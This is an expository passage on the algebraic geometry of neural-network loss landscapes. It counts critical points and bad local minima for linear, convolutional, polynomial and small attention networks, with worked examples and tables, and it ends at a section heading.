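Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that a linear network with one hidden layer has no bad local minima for squared error, and they conjectured the same for deeper networks. Their proof required as many outputs as inputs and a hidden layer narrower than either. Kawaguchi proved the conjecture for any depth and any widths, as long as there are at least as many inputs as outputs and the data satisfy certain rank conditions. Kawaguchi also assumed that certain eigenvalues, the squares of the singular values of T, are all different. Trager and colleagues later showed that every local minimum on the determinantal variety is global even when some singular values are equal.

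In *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, Laurent and von Brecht (2017) allowed any differentiable convex loss instead of only squared error, and needed no conditions on the data. Their theorem requires the network to be filling. A classifier meets this requirement if every hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes.

The proof starts from a local minimum and changes the weights slightly without changing the product W. This is possible when the early layers lose information, because changing how a later layer maps signals that never reach it doesn't affect W. The new weights have the same loss and, if the change is small enough, are also a local minimum, so the gradient with respect to the weights is zero there too. Combining this condition across many such changes shows that the gradient of the loss with respect to W is zero. For a convex loss, W is then a global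 minimum.

The loss must be differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht give a counterexample with one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs p and q, in which the loss is essentially

|p| + max(1 − q, 0).

The lowest possible loss is 0, reached for example at p = 0 and q = 1. Let w be the weight into the hidden neuron, and a and b the weights out of it, so that p = wa and q = wb. At w = 0, a = 1 and b = 0, the loss is 1. Nearby, it is 1 + |w|a − wb, which is at least 1 because a is larger than |b|, so the point is a bad local minimum. If we replace |p| with p², the loss becomes 1 + w²a² − wb. This is below 1 when b is positive and w is positive but small enough, so the point is no longer a local minimum.

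Trager and colleagues explain these results using the geometry of the function space. When the loss is smooth and convex, the bad local minima of a linear network are always pure, so we can look for them in function space and ignore the weights. If the network is filling, its function space is flat, so a convex loss has no bad minima there. Bad minima are possible in the curved function space of a non-filling network, but the Eckart–Young theorem rules them out for squared error.

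| Architecture | Squared error | Other smooth convex losses |
|---|---|---|
| Filling | no bad local minima | no bad local minima |
| Non-filling | no bad local minima | bad local minima possible |

This makes linear networks a weak guide to nonlinear ones. The result for filling networks requires a flat function space, and the result for non-filling networks requires a special match between the variety and the distance. Kawaguchi extended the theorem to networks with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. But the extension assumes that each path through the network is on or off at random, independently of the input and the weights, and averaging over this randomness makes the network linear again. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) shows that under more realistic conditions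 even a slight nonlinearity can produce bad minima.

### Thirty-nine critical points instead of three

The Eckart–Young count applies to squared error because multiplying by P turns the loss into the ordinary distance without changing ranks. This argument generally fails if each entry of the matrix has its own weight in the loss. It can also fail if some outputs are missing for some training examples, because each output then has its own set of training inputs and there is no single matrix P.

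For 3 × 3 matrices of rank at most 1, a generic quadratic loss has 39 complex critical points, compared with 3 for squared error. The 39 is the sum of the polar degrees of the variety formed by these matrices, which are 6, 12, 12, 6 and 3. Squared error has 36 fewer critical points because of how this variety meets the isotropic quadric, the set of complex matrices of length zero. The squared length of a rank-one matrix uvᵀ is (u·u)(v·v), so the quadric meets the variety in two pieces that cross each other, one where u·u = 0 and one where v·v = 0. A generic quadric would meet it in a single smooth piece.

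The gap widens quickly for larger matrices. Ottaviani, Spaenlehauer and Sturmfels (2013), in *Exact Solutions in Structured Low-Rank Approximation*, compare the two counts for n × n matrices of rank at most n − 1. There are n critical points with equal weights, but with generic weights there are 6 for n = 2, 39 for n = 3, 284 for n = 4 and 2,205 for n = 5.

Trager and colleagues ran an experiment to see how many of the 39 points are real and how many are minima. In each of 2,000 trials, they drew a random 3 × 3 target and a random linear change of coordinates on the nine-dimensional space of matrices, which defines a new quadratic loss. All the entries were whole numbers from −10 to 10. They checked that there were 39 complex critical points, and then counted the real ones and the local minima numerically. The table gives the number of trials with each result:

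| Local minima | 3 real | 5 real | 7 real | 9 real | 11 real | 13 real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476 | 120 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 597 |
| 2 | 0 | 805 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,005 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 228 | 116 | 21 | 0 | 365 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 12 | 5 | 33 |

On average, about 5.3 of the 39 complex critical points were real and 1.9 were local minima, so the complex count was a very loose upper bound on both. The count was also the same in every trial, so it could not be used to tell the 597 trials with a single minimum from the 1,403 with bad minima.

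The number of real critical points is more informative, but it does not determine the number of minima either. Trials with nine real critical points had two, three or four minima. However, k minima require at least 2k + 1 real critical points. This follows from Morse theory, which relates the critical points of a function to the topology of the space it is defined on. For this variety and a generic quadratic loss, there must be at least as many saddles of index 1 as minima, and exactly one more critical point of even index than of odd index. There must therefore be at least three real critical points, and 476 trials had only three.

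The random changes of coordinates distorted the distance strongly, so the experiment does not show how often a loss mildly different from squared error has bad minima. Even a tiny generic change to squared error raises the number of complex critical points from 3 to 39. But if the target's singular values are well separated, such a change only moves the three real critical points slightly and adds no new real ones. A small change can create bad minima only if the target has nearly equal singular values. Similarly, slightly unequal weights on the circle give four real critical points only for targets near the centre.

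Random trials can also miss extreme cases. Ottaviani and colleagues had already constructed a weighted problem for 3 × 3 matrices of rank 1 in which 19 of the 39 critical points are real and 7 are local minima. William Rey had asked whether the number of local minima could exceed the smaller dimension of the matrix, here 3, and this example showed that it could. Three of the seven are global minima, with a loss of about 43,557. Three more have a loss of about 43,632, less than 0.2% higher, so a training run that ended at one of them would be close to optimal. The seventh, a matrix whose entries all equal −25.375, has a loss of about 75,701, which is 74% above the global minimum.

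## How does convolution change the count?

A fully connected linear network has few critical functions because squared error happens to suit matrices of bounded rank. It does not suit the matrices of a convolutional network in the same way. A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along its input and outputs a weighted sum at each position. The stride is the number of places the filter moves between sums. Without activation functions the network is still linear, but its matrices have many zeros and repeated entries.

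### Layers as polynomial factors

Suppose two layers with filters (a, b) and (c, d) act with stride one on the inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃. The first layer outputs az₁ + bz₂ and az₂ + bz₃, and the second combines them into

c(az₁ + bz₂) + d(az₂ + bz₃) = acz₁ + (ad + bc)z₂ + bdz₃.

The same three coefficients appear in the product

(ax + by)(cx + dy) = acx² + (ad + bc)xy + bdy².

*Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Kohn, Merkh and colleagues, 2022) uses this correspondence for any number of layers. A filter of width k becomes a polynomial of degree k − 1, and stacking layers multiplies their polynomials. The function space therefore consists of the polynomials that split into real factors with degrees set by the filter widths.

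In the example, Ax² + Bxy + Cy² splits into two real factors exactly when B² ≥ 4AC. The function space is a three-dimensional region whose boundary is the cone B² = 4AC. The neurovariety is defined by polynomial equations alone, without the inequality, so it is the whole space of quadratics and has ED degree 1. Its one critical point is the target itself, which the network cannot express if the target has no real roots.

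In longer networks with stride one, each filter of even width corresponds to a polynomial of odd degree, which has at least one real root. A network can express a polynomial if and only if the polynomial has at least as many real roots, counted with multiplicity, as the network has filters of even width. The architecture is filling when at most one width is even, because a single even width makes the network's polynomial odd in degree, which guarantees the one real root required.

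### Four critical points on a boundary

Let the target be 6x² + 5y², which has no real roots, and let the inputs be uncorrelated with equal variance. Up to scale and a constant, the loss is then

(ac − 6)² + (ad + bc)² + (bd − 5)².

The best function must lie on the cone, where every function has the form ±(px + qy)². With the plus sign, the loss is (p² − 6)² + 4p²q² + (q² − 5)². Setting its derivatives in p and q to zero gives four nonzero functions. The minus sign adds no others.

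| Critical function | Loss | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 6x² | 25 | global minimum |
| 5y² | 36 | bad local minimum |
| (2x + √7y)²/3 | 41.3 | saddle |
| (2x − √7y)²/3 | 41.3 | saddle |

All four are also critical points in the space of weights. If both filters equal w, changing one to w + δ and the other to w − δ gives the product w² − δ², which is the same for δ and −δ. The map from weights to functions folds at the cone, so to first order, changing the weights can only move the function along the cone. Descent can therefore end at 5y². Pierre Baldi asked in 1989 whether linear networks that are not fully connected can have bad local minima, and Kohn and colleagues showed that they can.

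Whether the bad minimum exists depends on the distribution of the inputs. If z₂ has half the variance of the other two inputs, the middle term of the loss on the cone becomes 2p²q². The two saddles disappear and 5y² becomes a saddle, leaving 6x² as the only minimum. This weighting is the Bombieri norm. For polynomials of degree n with a repeated root, the ED degree is n in the Bombieri norm and 3n − 2 for a generic distance. Equal weights give the generic count on the cone, unlike on the circle.

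### Repeated roots inside the function space

Filters that share a root can also trap gradient descent far from any boundary. Kohn and colleagues give an example with filters of widths 2 and 3, which can express every cubic. The target is (x + y)(x² + 0.1y²), and the first coefficient of the first filter is fixed at 1 to remove the freedom to rescale. The loss then has ten complex critical points. Three are factorizations of the target, one for each root that the first filter can take. The other seven are spurious, which matches the generic ED degree of the cubics with a repeated root. Three of the spurious points are real, and one of these is a bad local minimum with a loss of about 0.009. There, the network's function is roughly (x + 0.058y)²(x + 0.884y), and both filters contain the factor x + 0.058y.

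In a fully connected linear network with a smooth convex loss, no spurious point can be a bad minimum, because some nearby weights give the same function but are not critical. This argument fails for convolutional networks because a nonzero polynomial has only finitely many factorizations of the required kind, apart from rescaling the factors, and rescaling a critical point always gives another critical point.

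For generic data, every critical function of a stride-one network other than the target has repeated roots and is a critical point among the polynomials with the same pattern of repetition. Such a function comes from critical weights exactly when the network can distribute the roots among its filters so that no filter has a repeated root. The count therefore depends on how many roots each layer's filter has, even among networks with the same function space.

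A two-layer network with filters of widths 4 and 2 expresses the same functions as a three-layer network with filters of widths 3, 2 and 2, namely the quartics with at least two real roots. The two-layer network can have critical functions with one double root, which gives at most 1 + 10 = 11 critical functions in total. The three-layer network can also have critical functions with a triple root or two double roots, which raises the bound to 1 + 10 + 12 + 13 = 36.

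Many of these critical points are not real. For the target 2x⁴ + 5x²y² + 2y⁴, the quartics with repeated roots contain 45 critical points over the complex numbers, of which 17 are real. Only four of the 17 have the single double root that the two-layer network allows, and its training runs ended at two of those four.

### Where gradient descent ended

Kohn and colleagues trained five stride-one architectures on 10,000 random data sets each, with ten examples per data set. They drew the inputs, outputs and starting weights from standard normal distributions and used a step size of 0.01. A run ended when the squared length of the gradient fell to 10⁻¹⁴, and they discarded runs that had not reached that value after 15,000 steps.

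With two filters of width 2, the network could express 66% of the targets, and descent found all of them. For the other 34%, it always ended on the boundary. The quartic networks did worse. The table averages over the starting points:

| Real roots of the target | Where descent ended | Widths 4, 2 | Widths 3, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (73% of targets) | at the target | 86% | 51% |
| | at a spurious point in the interior | 13% | 47% |
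| | on the boundary | 1% | 1% |
| None (22% of targets) | on the boundary | 94% | 83% |
| | at a spurious point in the interior | 6% | 17% |

Both networks can express every target with two real roots, but the three-layer network missed about half of them. Its higher count is consistent with this result, but less so with the results for the remaining 5% of targets, which have four real roots. Both networks found nearly all of these, and so did a network with four filters of width 2, which can express only quartics with four real roots. The same rule gives a bound of 46 for that network. At least for these targets, the extra critical points rarely kept a network from finding the target.

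A second experiment compared the two distances, using 500 targets and 50 starts for each. With widths 3, 2 and 2, all runs reached the same function for 22.5% of targets under the ordinary distance and 32% under the Bombieri norm. The bound on the number of critical functions falls from 36 to 16, so an increase was expected, but it was modest.

### Larger strides remove the repeated roots

If the first layer has stride s, the second layer's polynomial contains only powers of xˢ and yˢ. For two filters of width 2 and s = 2, the product is

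(ax + by)(cx² + dy²) = acx³ + bcx²y + adxy² + bdy³.

These four coefficients are the entries of a 2 × 2 matrix of rank at most 1. The function space is now a curved three-dimensional variety with no boundary, and its only singular point is zero. The stride of the last layer does not affect the combined filter, so the condition "all strides above one" does not apply to it.

Kohn, Montúfar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks* that networks with all strides above one avoid the complications of stride one for almost all data sets with enough examples. Every critical point then either gives the zero function or is pure, and the function of a pure critical point is a smooth interior point of the function space.

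The proof compares dimensions. Suppose that the polynomials of two layers share a factor xˢ + eyˢ. This puts s conditions on the weights, because the first layer's polynomial must have all s roots of the factor. It also removes at most one direction in which the weights can change the function, so a critical point has to satisfy at most one equation fewer. When s = 1, the removed equation can offset the added condition, and generic data can produce such critical points. When s ≥ 2, there are more added conditions than removed equations, so only exceptional data can produce them.

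Some of these function spaces have boundaries. For example, with filter widths 3 and 2 and stride 2, the coefficients (A, B, C, D, E) of a quartic must satisfy AD² + B²E = BCD and C² ≥ 4AE. But the boundary has at least two dimensions fewer than the function space, and for generic data no nonzero critical points lie on it. If some earlier layers have stride one, their filters can share roots again and spurious critical points can return.

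### From 3 critical functions to 39

The ED degree now counts every nonzero critical function, since none lies on a boundary or at a singular point. Shahverdi (2024), in *Algebraic Complexity and Neurovariety of Linear Convolutional Networks*, computed it for networks with at least two layers and all strides above one. It equals the generic ED degree of a Segre variety, the set of all tensors of rank at most 1. The entries of such a tensor are all the products of one weight from each filter. The network's coefficients are sums of these products, and this summing does not change the polar degrees.

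Two filters of width 3 therefore give 39 complex critical functions. A fully connected network with three inputs, one hidden neuron and three outputs also has six weights but only three critical functions of rank 1, because the data apply the same weighting to every row of the matrix. In the convolutional network, all the entries of the matrix form one long filter, and correlations between inputs can weight each pair of entries differently.

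The theorem on larger strides describes where the critical points are but does not rule out bad minima. With two filters of width 3 and stride 3, the nine coefficients form a 3 × 3 matrix of rank at most 1. Trager and colleagues tested random losses on such matrices, and these losses are exactly this network's squared errors on nine training examples with random whole-number inputs. Bad minima appeared in about 70% of the trials. They become less likely with many examples whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because the loss then approaches the ordinary distance, which has no bad minima on these matrices.

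### Powers as activation functions

Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks*, add a nonlinearity by raising each hidden neuron's output to a fixed power r. With r = 2, two filters of width 2 and stride 2, the network computes

c(az₁ + bz₂)² + d(az₃ + bz₄)².

Its coefficients are a²c, 2abc, b²c, a²d, 2abd and b²d. Each has degree 2 in the first filter and degree 1 in the second. Products of this kind, with a fixed degree for each filter, form a Segre–Veronese variety. In a network with L layers, the degrees are r^(L−1) for the first filter, r^(L−2) for the second, and so on down to 1 for the last.

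Shahverdi and colleagues show that almost every function in such a network's function space comes from a single choice of weights, up to rescaling the filters. The function space has no boundary, and its singular points come from smaller networks in which certain weights are zero. For large generic data sets, none of these singular points is critical except the zero function. Counting critical functions is therefore almost the same as counting critical weights up to rescaling.

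An upper bound on the count comes from a formula that Kozhasov and colleagues proved in 2023 for the generic ED degree of Segre–Veronese varieties. Let filter i have width pᵢ + 1 and degree mᵢ, and let P be the sum of the pᵢ. The generic ED degree is the sum over t = 0, 1, …, P of

(−1)^t · (2^(P+1−t) − 1) · (P − t)! · c_t.

To find c_t, write t as t₁ + … + t_L in every possible way with 0 ≤ tᵢ ≤ pᵢ. For each way, multiply together the factors

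(pᵢ + 1 choose tᵢ) · mᵢ^(pᵢ−tᵢ) / (pᵢ − tᵢ)!

for all the filters, and then add up the products.

In the squaring example, p₁ = p₂ = 1, m₁ = 2 and m₂ = 1. This gives c₀ = 2, c₁ = 6 and c₂ = 4, so the generic ED degree is

7·2·2 − 3·1·6 + 1·1·4 = 28 − 18 + 4 = 14.

If the activation is the r-th power instead, the formula gives 8r − 2. Setting every mᵢ to 1 gives the count for linear networks with all strides above one. The table shows how both numbers grow:

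| Filter widths | Linear, strides above one | Squaring activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 34 | 404 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 280 | 29,592 |
| 3, 3 | 39 | 219 |
| 4, 4 | 284 | 3,772 |

The linear counts are exact for generic data, and the squaring counts are upper bounds. Depth affects the count much more with the squaring activation, because each new layer also doubles the degree of every earlier filter. Four filters of width 2 and two filters of width 4 both have eight weights. Their counts are nearly equal without the activation, but with it the deeper network's bound is almost eight times as large.

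## What are the counts for polynomial networks and attention?

Like polynomial convolutional networks, fully connected networks can raise the weighted sum at each hidden neuron to a fixed power d. Kileel, Trager and Bruna studied such networks at any depth in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2019) and proposed the dimension of the neurovariety as a measure of a network's expressive power. Most counts of critical points, however, are for networks with a single hidden layer.

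### Sums of powers

With n inputs, k hidden neurons, one output and no biases, the network computes

f(x) = α₁(w₁·x)^d + … + α_k(w_k·x)^d.

Each term is a power of a linear form. Its coefficients fit into a symmetric tensor, an array with d indices whose entries stay the same when the indices are reordered. The tensor of a single power has rank 1, so a sum of k powers has rank at most k. The network's function space is therefore the set of symmetric tensors of rank at most k. For d = 2, these are symmetric matrices.

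*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ranges of width. The functions a narrow network can express form a curved set of lower dimension than the space around it. Networks of intermediate width can express a full-dimensional part of that space, and wide networks can express all of it. For example, three cubing neurons with two inputs can express every homogeneous cubic, but two can express only those with exactly one real root. With either two or three neurons, the neurovariety is the whole space, so the ED degree is 1.

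If the target is x₁²x₂, two neurons can approach it but never reach it. The function

((x₁ + εx₂)³ − x₁³)/(3ε)

tends to x₁²x₂ as ε tends to zero, while the output weights ±1/(3ε) go to infinity. The loss then has no global minimum at all.

Counting weights usually shows how wide a network must be for its neurovariety to fill the space. *The Alexander-Hirschowitz Theorem for Neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) lists the exceptions. For example, seven cubing neurons with five inputs have 35 weights that matter, and a homogeneous cubic in five variables has 35 coefficients. The neurovariety is still a curved hypersurface, even though the equal counts suggest that it fills the space and has an ED degree of 1.

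### Squaring neurons and Gaussian inputs

A network with squaring neurons and one output computes xᵀSx, where S is a symmetric matrix of rank at most k. Suppose the target is xᵀTx and the n eigenvalues of T are distinct and nonzero. For the Frobenius distance, which sums the squared differences between matrix entries, each critical point of rank k keeps k of T's eigenvalues, with their eigenvectors, and sets the rest to zero. There are n choose k such points, as in the Eckart–Young theorem.

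No distribution of inputs gives the Frobenius distance, however. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the average squared error is

2‖S − T‖² + (tr(S − T))².

Arjevani and colleagues prove a version of the Eckart–Young theorem for this loss. For generic targets there are again n choose k critical points, and each keeps k eigenvectors of T. But each kept eigenvalue increases by the sum of the omitted eigenvalues divided by k + 2. This happens because squares are never negative, so the kept terms can partly make up for the average of the omitted ones.

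The theorem also gives the index. For each pair of a kept eigenvalue σᵢ and an omitted one σⱼ, the loss curves downward as the kept eigenvector rotates towards the omitted one if σᵢ + c is positive and σⱼ is larger than σᵢ, or if σᵢ + c is negative and σⱼ is smaller. Arjevani and colleagues derive this rule from a general theorem about distances. The index equals the number of times, counted with multiplicity, that the target meets the ED discriminant as it moves in a straight line from the critical function to its actual position. Here, the discriminant consists of the matrices with repeated eigenvalues.

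If all the eigenvalues are positive, the only local minimum keeps the k largest. Targets with eigenvalues of both signs can have bad minima, even with Gaussian inputs. Two targets for a network with two inputs and one neuron illustrate this:

| Target | Critical function | Loss | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁² − 2x₂² | 2.33x₁² | 10.7 | global minimum |
| | −x₂² | 24 | bad local minimum |
| 4x₁² − x₂² | 3.67x₁² | 2.7 | global minimum |
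| | 0.33x₂² | 42.7 | saddle |

In the first case, a path from −x₂² to 2.33x₁² must pass through the zero function, because a single neuron cannot otherwise change the sign of its output. In the second, both critical functions are positive, and a rotation leads from one to the other. Both targets have two critical functions, but they differ in the number of minima.

Extra width does not remove every bad minimum. Arjevani and colleagues consider an even power d and a target that is positive for every nonzero input. If all the input weights are zero and all the output weights are negative, small changes to the weights can only make the output zero or negative, so they cannot improve the fit. These weights are therefore a bad local minimum at any width, even when the network can express the target exactly and the ED degree is 1.

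Gradient descent can also converge to such minima. In the limit of small steps, αᵢ² − ‖wᵢ‖²/d stays constant for each neuron. If it starts positive, αᵢ can never reach zero and so never changes sign. If this holds for every neuron and all the output weights start negative, the network can never learn a positive target. With random signs, such a start becomes very unlikely as the width grows.

### Other inputs

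Gaussian inputs are a special case. Suppose the inputs are independent, with a common symmetric distribution that has variance 1 and fourth moment μ. Let the target be t₁x₁² + … + t_nx_n², and let the network have one neuron that computes (v·x)². The loss depends on v only through the squares aᵢ = vᵢ². At a critical point, every coordinate has either vᵢ = 0 or

3(a₁ + … + a_n) + (μ − 3)aᵢ = (μ − 1)tᵢ + (t₁ + … + t_n).

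For Gaussian inputs, μ is 3 and the left side is the same for every i, so if the tᵢ are all different, only one coordinate of v can be nonzero. This gives n critical functions. For most other values of μ, any set of coordinates can be nonzero. Each choice determines the aᵢ, and each nonzero vᵢ can be positive or negative. Since v and −v give the same function, the total is (3ⁿ − 1)/2. For n = 10, this is 29,524 critical functions, compared with 10 for Gaussian inputs.

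Arjevani and colleagues prove that there are distributions for which the loss has this many critical points on a set of diagonal targets with positive volume. They warn that theory based only on Gaussian data can therefore be misleading. The extra critical points can change the outcome of training even with two inputs. For the target 3x₁² + x₂², inputs drawn uniformly from an interval (μ = 9/5) give a bad minimum that Gaussian inputs do not:

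| Inputs | Critical function | Loss | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.33x₁² | 2.7 | global minimum |
| | 2x₂² | 24 | saddle |
| Uniform | 3.56x₁² | 1.2 | global minimum |
| | 2.67x₂² | 11.2 | bad local minimum |
| | (0.71x₁ + 1.35x₂)² | 12 | saddle |
| | (0.71x₁ − 1.35x₂)² | 12 | saddle |

Arjevani and colleagues introduce the teacher-metric discriminant to describe such changes. The "teacher" is the target, and the "metric" is the distance determined by the input distribution. The discriminant consists of the pairs of a target and a distance at which critical points merge, so it also accounts for changes in the data distribution, unlike the ordinary ED discriminant, which is defined for a single fixed distance. A single polynomial equation describes it.

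Even for one squaring neuron with two inputs, the polynomial has 5,938 terms. Requiring the distance to come from a distribution of inputs leaves 2,060. For the independent inputs above and a target t₁x₁² + t₂x₂², the equation reduces to

(μ² − 3)t₁ = 2μt₂,

or the same with t₁ and t₂ exchanged. For uniform inputs, critical points therefore merge when one coefficient is 15 times the other. If the target changes from 3x₁² + x₂² to 20x₁² + x₂², the two saddles merge with the bad minimum on the way, and a single saddle remains. For Gaussian inputs, the equation becomes t₁ = t₂.

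A critical point can change type without merging with another. With Gaussian inputs, changing the target from 3x₁² − 2x₂² to 4x₁² − x₂² turns a bad minimum into a saddle. This happens when the critical point's coefficient passes through zero, the singular point of the function space.

The choice of distance matters for wider networks too. In *On the Euclidean Distance Degree of Quadratic Two-Neuron Neural Networks*, Graziani (2025) studied networks with two squaring neurons and three inputs, whose functions correspond to symmetric 3 × 3 matrices with determinant zero. Graziani counted the critical points by homotopy continuation, which gradually changes a system of equations with known solutions into the one to be solved and tracks the solutions numerically. There were 13 critical points for a random distance, whatever the target, but only 3 for the Bombieri norm, which for quadratic functions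 gives the Frobenius distance.

### Several outputs

*Geometry of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kubjas, Li and Wiesmann, 2024) defines the learning degree of a network as the number of complex critical points of its training loss on the smooth part of the neurovariety, for generic training data. For squared error, the learning degree is the ED degree for the distances that training data can produce, so it is at most the generic ED degree. Kubjas and colleagues prove that the two degrees are equal for networks with one output.

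They worked out the bound for two inputs, two squaring neurons and m outputs. Each output is a combination of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², so an m × 3 matrix of coefficients describes the function. With only two neurons, this matrix has rank at most 2. For m ≥ 3, its generic ED degree is

8m² − 12m + 3,

which is 39 for three outputs and 683 for ten. With two outputs, the neurovariety is the whole space and the count is 1.

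For three outputs, Kubjas and colleagues counted the critical points numerically, with distance defined by a random data set. They found three, all real, instead of 39, and left the difference for future work. The argument for fully connected linear networks explains the difference, because the network is linear in the three monomials and the data weight every row of the matrix in the same way. The Eckart–Young theorem then gives "3 choose 2" critical points, so the learning degree is 3 for three or more outputs.

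Only one of the three is a local minimum on the neurovariety, but training can end elsewhere. Kubjas and colleagues trained the three-output network on 5,000 data sets of 50 points each, generated from random quadratic functions. They found 17 distinct functions that the network learned at least ten times. The most common one had a coefficient matrix of rank 2, and a test with small perturbations indicated that it was a local minimum. The other 16 had matrices of rank 1, which are singular points, so they are not part of the learning degree. Some of these may only be places where descent was slow, since each run stopped after 15,000 passes through the data or once the gradient was small. Real weights also cannot produce every matrix of rank 2, so the network may be unable to represent the best function on the neurovariety.

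Graziani extended the count to other activation powers and widths in the 2026 paper. With the number of inputs n, the width k and the power d fixed, the generic ED degree is eventually a polynomial in the number of outputs m. To see what determines its growth, fix the input weights of the hidden neurons. The k powers (w₁·x)^d, …, (w_k·x)^d span a space of polynomials, and every output of the network belongs to that space. Let Σ be the variety formed by all the spaces that arise in this way, together with their limits, and let b be its dimension. If d is at least k, then b = k(n − 1), because each neuron has n − 1 independent ratios between its input weights. For m ≥ k + b, the generic ED degree is

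(4^b · deg(Σ)/b!) · m^b + lower powers of m.

In the standard coordinates for spaces of polynomials, the degree of Σ is the number of points where it meets a general linear space of complementary dimension.

For two inputs and two neurons, b is 2 and deg(Σ) is (d − 1)². Graziani's complete formula for this case is

8(d − 1)²m² − 12(d − 1)m + 3, for m ≥ 4.

Squaring neurons give the earlier formula. With four outputs, the count is 83 for squaring neurons and 419 for cubing neurons. Under a mild condition, the generic ED degree of a deeper network is also a polynomial in m once m is large enough. The variety Σ is then formed from the polynomials that the network's last hidden layer computes, and its geometry is still an open question.

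For squared error, this growth stops once the number of outputs reaches N, the number of monomials. Once the input weights are fixed, ordinary least squares determines the output weights. The remaining error depends on the target only through the N × N matrix of inner products between the columns of the target's coefficient matrix, which has one column per monomial. With at least N outputs, every such matrix of inner products is already possible, so adding outputs cannot change the count for generic data. The generic ED degree becomes a looser bound with every added output.

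### A small attention layer

Self-attention is the main component of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It updates each token in a sequence by combining information from all the tokens. The usual version contains exponentials, but the unnormalized or "lightning" version is polynomial. It computes

M ↦ V M Mᵀ A M,

where each column of M represents one token, and the matrices V and A contain the weights.

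Marchetti, Connelly and colleagues give an example with two tokens, two coordinates per token and one output number per token. If u and z are tokens, u contributes (V·u)(uᵀAz) to the output at z. Let a₁ and a₂ be the columns of A. The contribution is then

z₁(V·u)(a₁·u) + z₂(V·u)(a₂·u).

The layer is therefore described by two quadratic polynomials in u with a common factor V·u. If their coefficients are (c₁, c₂, c₃) and (c₄, c₅, c₆), they have a common factor exactly when

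(c₁c₆ − c₃c₄)² = (c₁c₅ − c₂c₄)(c₂c₆ − c₃c₅).

This degree-4 equation defines a hypersurface in six-dimensional space with generic ED degree 14. Another calculation gives the same number. The six coefficients are sums of products of an entry of V and an entry of A. The eight such products form a 2 × 4 matrix of rank 1, and the set of such matrices has generic ED degree 14.

For squared error, 14 is only an upper bound. The count leaves out the singular points, where the two quadratics are proportional and so share both factors. At such a point, two different choices of V usually give the same function, and the hypersurface crosses itself. Where the two factors coincide, the function space has a boundary. Every layer whose matrix A has rank 1 is a singular point, so the count omits any critical points among these layers.

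### Cubing neurons with biases

The networks so far have no biases, the constants that most networks add to their weighted sums. Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, classified all the critical points of a network that has them. It has one input, k cubing neurons and one output, and computes

f(x) = c + α₁(w₁x + b₁)³ + … + α_k(w_kx + b_k)³.

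The target is a straight line with nonzero slope, and the loss is the integral of the squared error over an interval. For the target x on the interval from −1 to 1, the critical functions are:

| Critical function | Loss | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | global minimum, only if k ≥ 3 |
| 1.4x³ | 0.107 | bad local minimum or saddle |
| 0.7(x − 0.378)³ + 0.302 | 0.187 | saddle |
| 0.7(x + 0.378)³ − 0.302 | 0.187 | saddle |
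| 0 | 0.667 | saddle |

Other lines and intervals give the same list after rescaling. Networks with three or more neurons have five critical functions, and those with one or two have four. In a narrow network, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but only if the weights go to infinity. With one neuron, for example, ((1 + εx)³ − 1)/(3ε) approaches x as ε tends to zero.

A network with three or more neurons can express every cubic polynomial, so its ED degree is 1 and only the target is a pure critical function. The other four are spurious. One of them, 1.4x³, can be either a bad minimum or a saddle, depending on the weights that produce it. If two neurons each contribute 0.7x³, shifting one to the left and the other to the right by δ gives

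0.7(x − δ)³ + 0.7(x + δ)³ = 1.4x³ + 4.2δ²x.

The added multiple of x reduces the error, so these weights are a saddle. If one neuron contributes a positive multiple of x³ and all the others contribute negative multiples, shifts that create no x² term add a negative multiple of x, which increases the error. Ibragimov and colleagues prove that such weights are a bad local minimum. With a single neuron, the weights that produce 1.4x³ are always a bad local minimum.

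## What happens to the count when data are scarce?

Most of the counts so far assume that the training examples determine a single target. With too few examples, many functions fit the data equally well, and the critical points can form curves and surfaces instead of being isolated.

### Functions that vanish on the data

Two examples do not determine a quadratic polynomial in one variable. If the inputs are 1 and 2, adding any multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2) to a polynomial leaves its values at both inputs unchanged, so the loss stays the same. In general, the polynomials that are zero at every training input form a linear space K, the kernel of the quadratic form that defines the loss. With m outputs, N monomials and s < N examples with generic inputs, each example puts one linear condition on the N coefficients of each output, so K has dimension m(N − s).

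When data are scarce, ordinary polynomial regression can fit them exactly. Its solutions form a flat space U + K, where U is any one solution. A network can fit the data exactly only if its function space X meets U + K. In three-dimensional space, for example, a line usually misses a curve but meets a surface at isolated points, counting complex ones. A plane usually meets a surface in a curve. Similarly, how X meets U + K depends on whether the dimension of K is less than, equal to, or greater than the codimension of X, which is the dimension of the surrounding space minus that of X.

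Marchetti, Connelly and colleagues turned this comparison into a theorem about the complex critical points on the smooth part of X. The theorem assumes a generic target and a generic quadratic loss with a kernel of dimension k.

If k is less than the codimension, the number of critical points is finite. Projecting X along K gives a variety in a smaller space, where the loss is a distance with no kernel. The critical points on X correspond one to one with those on the projection. If X is a cone, the projection has the same generic ED degree as X, so the count is the same as with plentiful data. Marchetti and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of varieties that are not cones.

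If k is at least the codimension, every smooth point of X with zero loss is critical. These points form a set whose dimension is k minus the codimension. There may also be finitely many critical points with nonzero loss, all on a part of X called the ramification locus.

### The equator of a sphere

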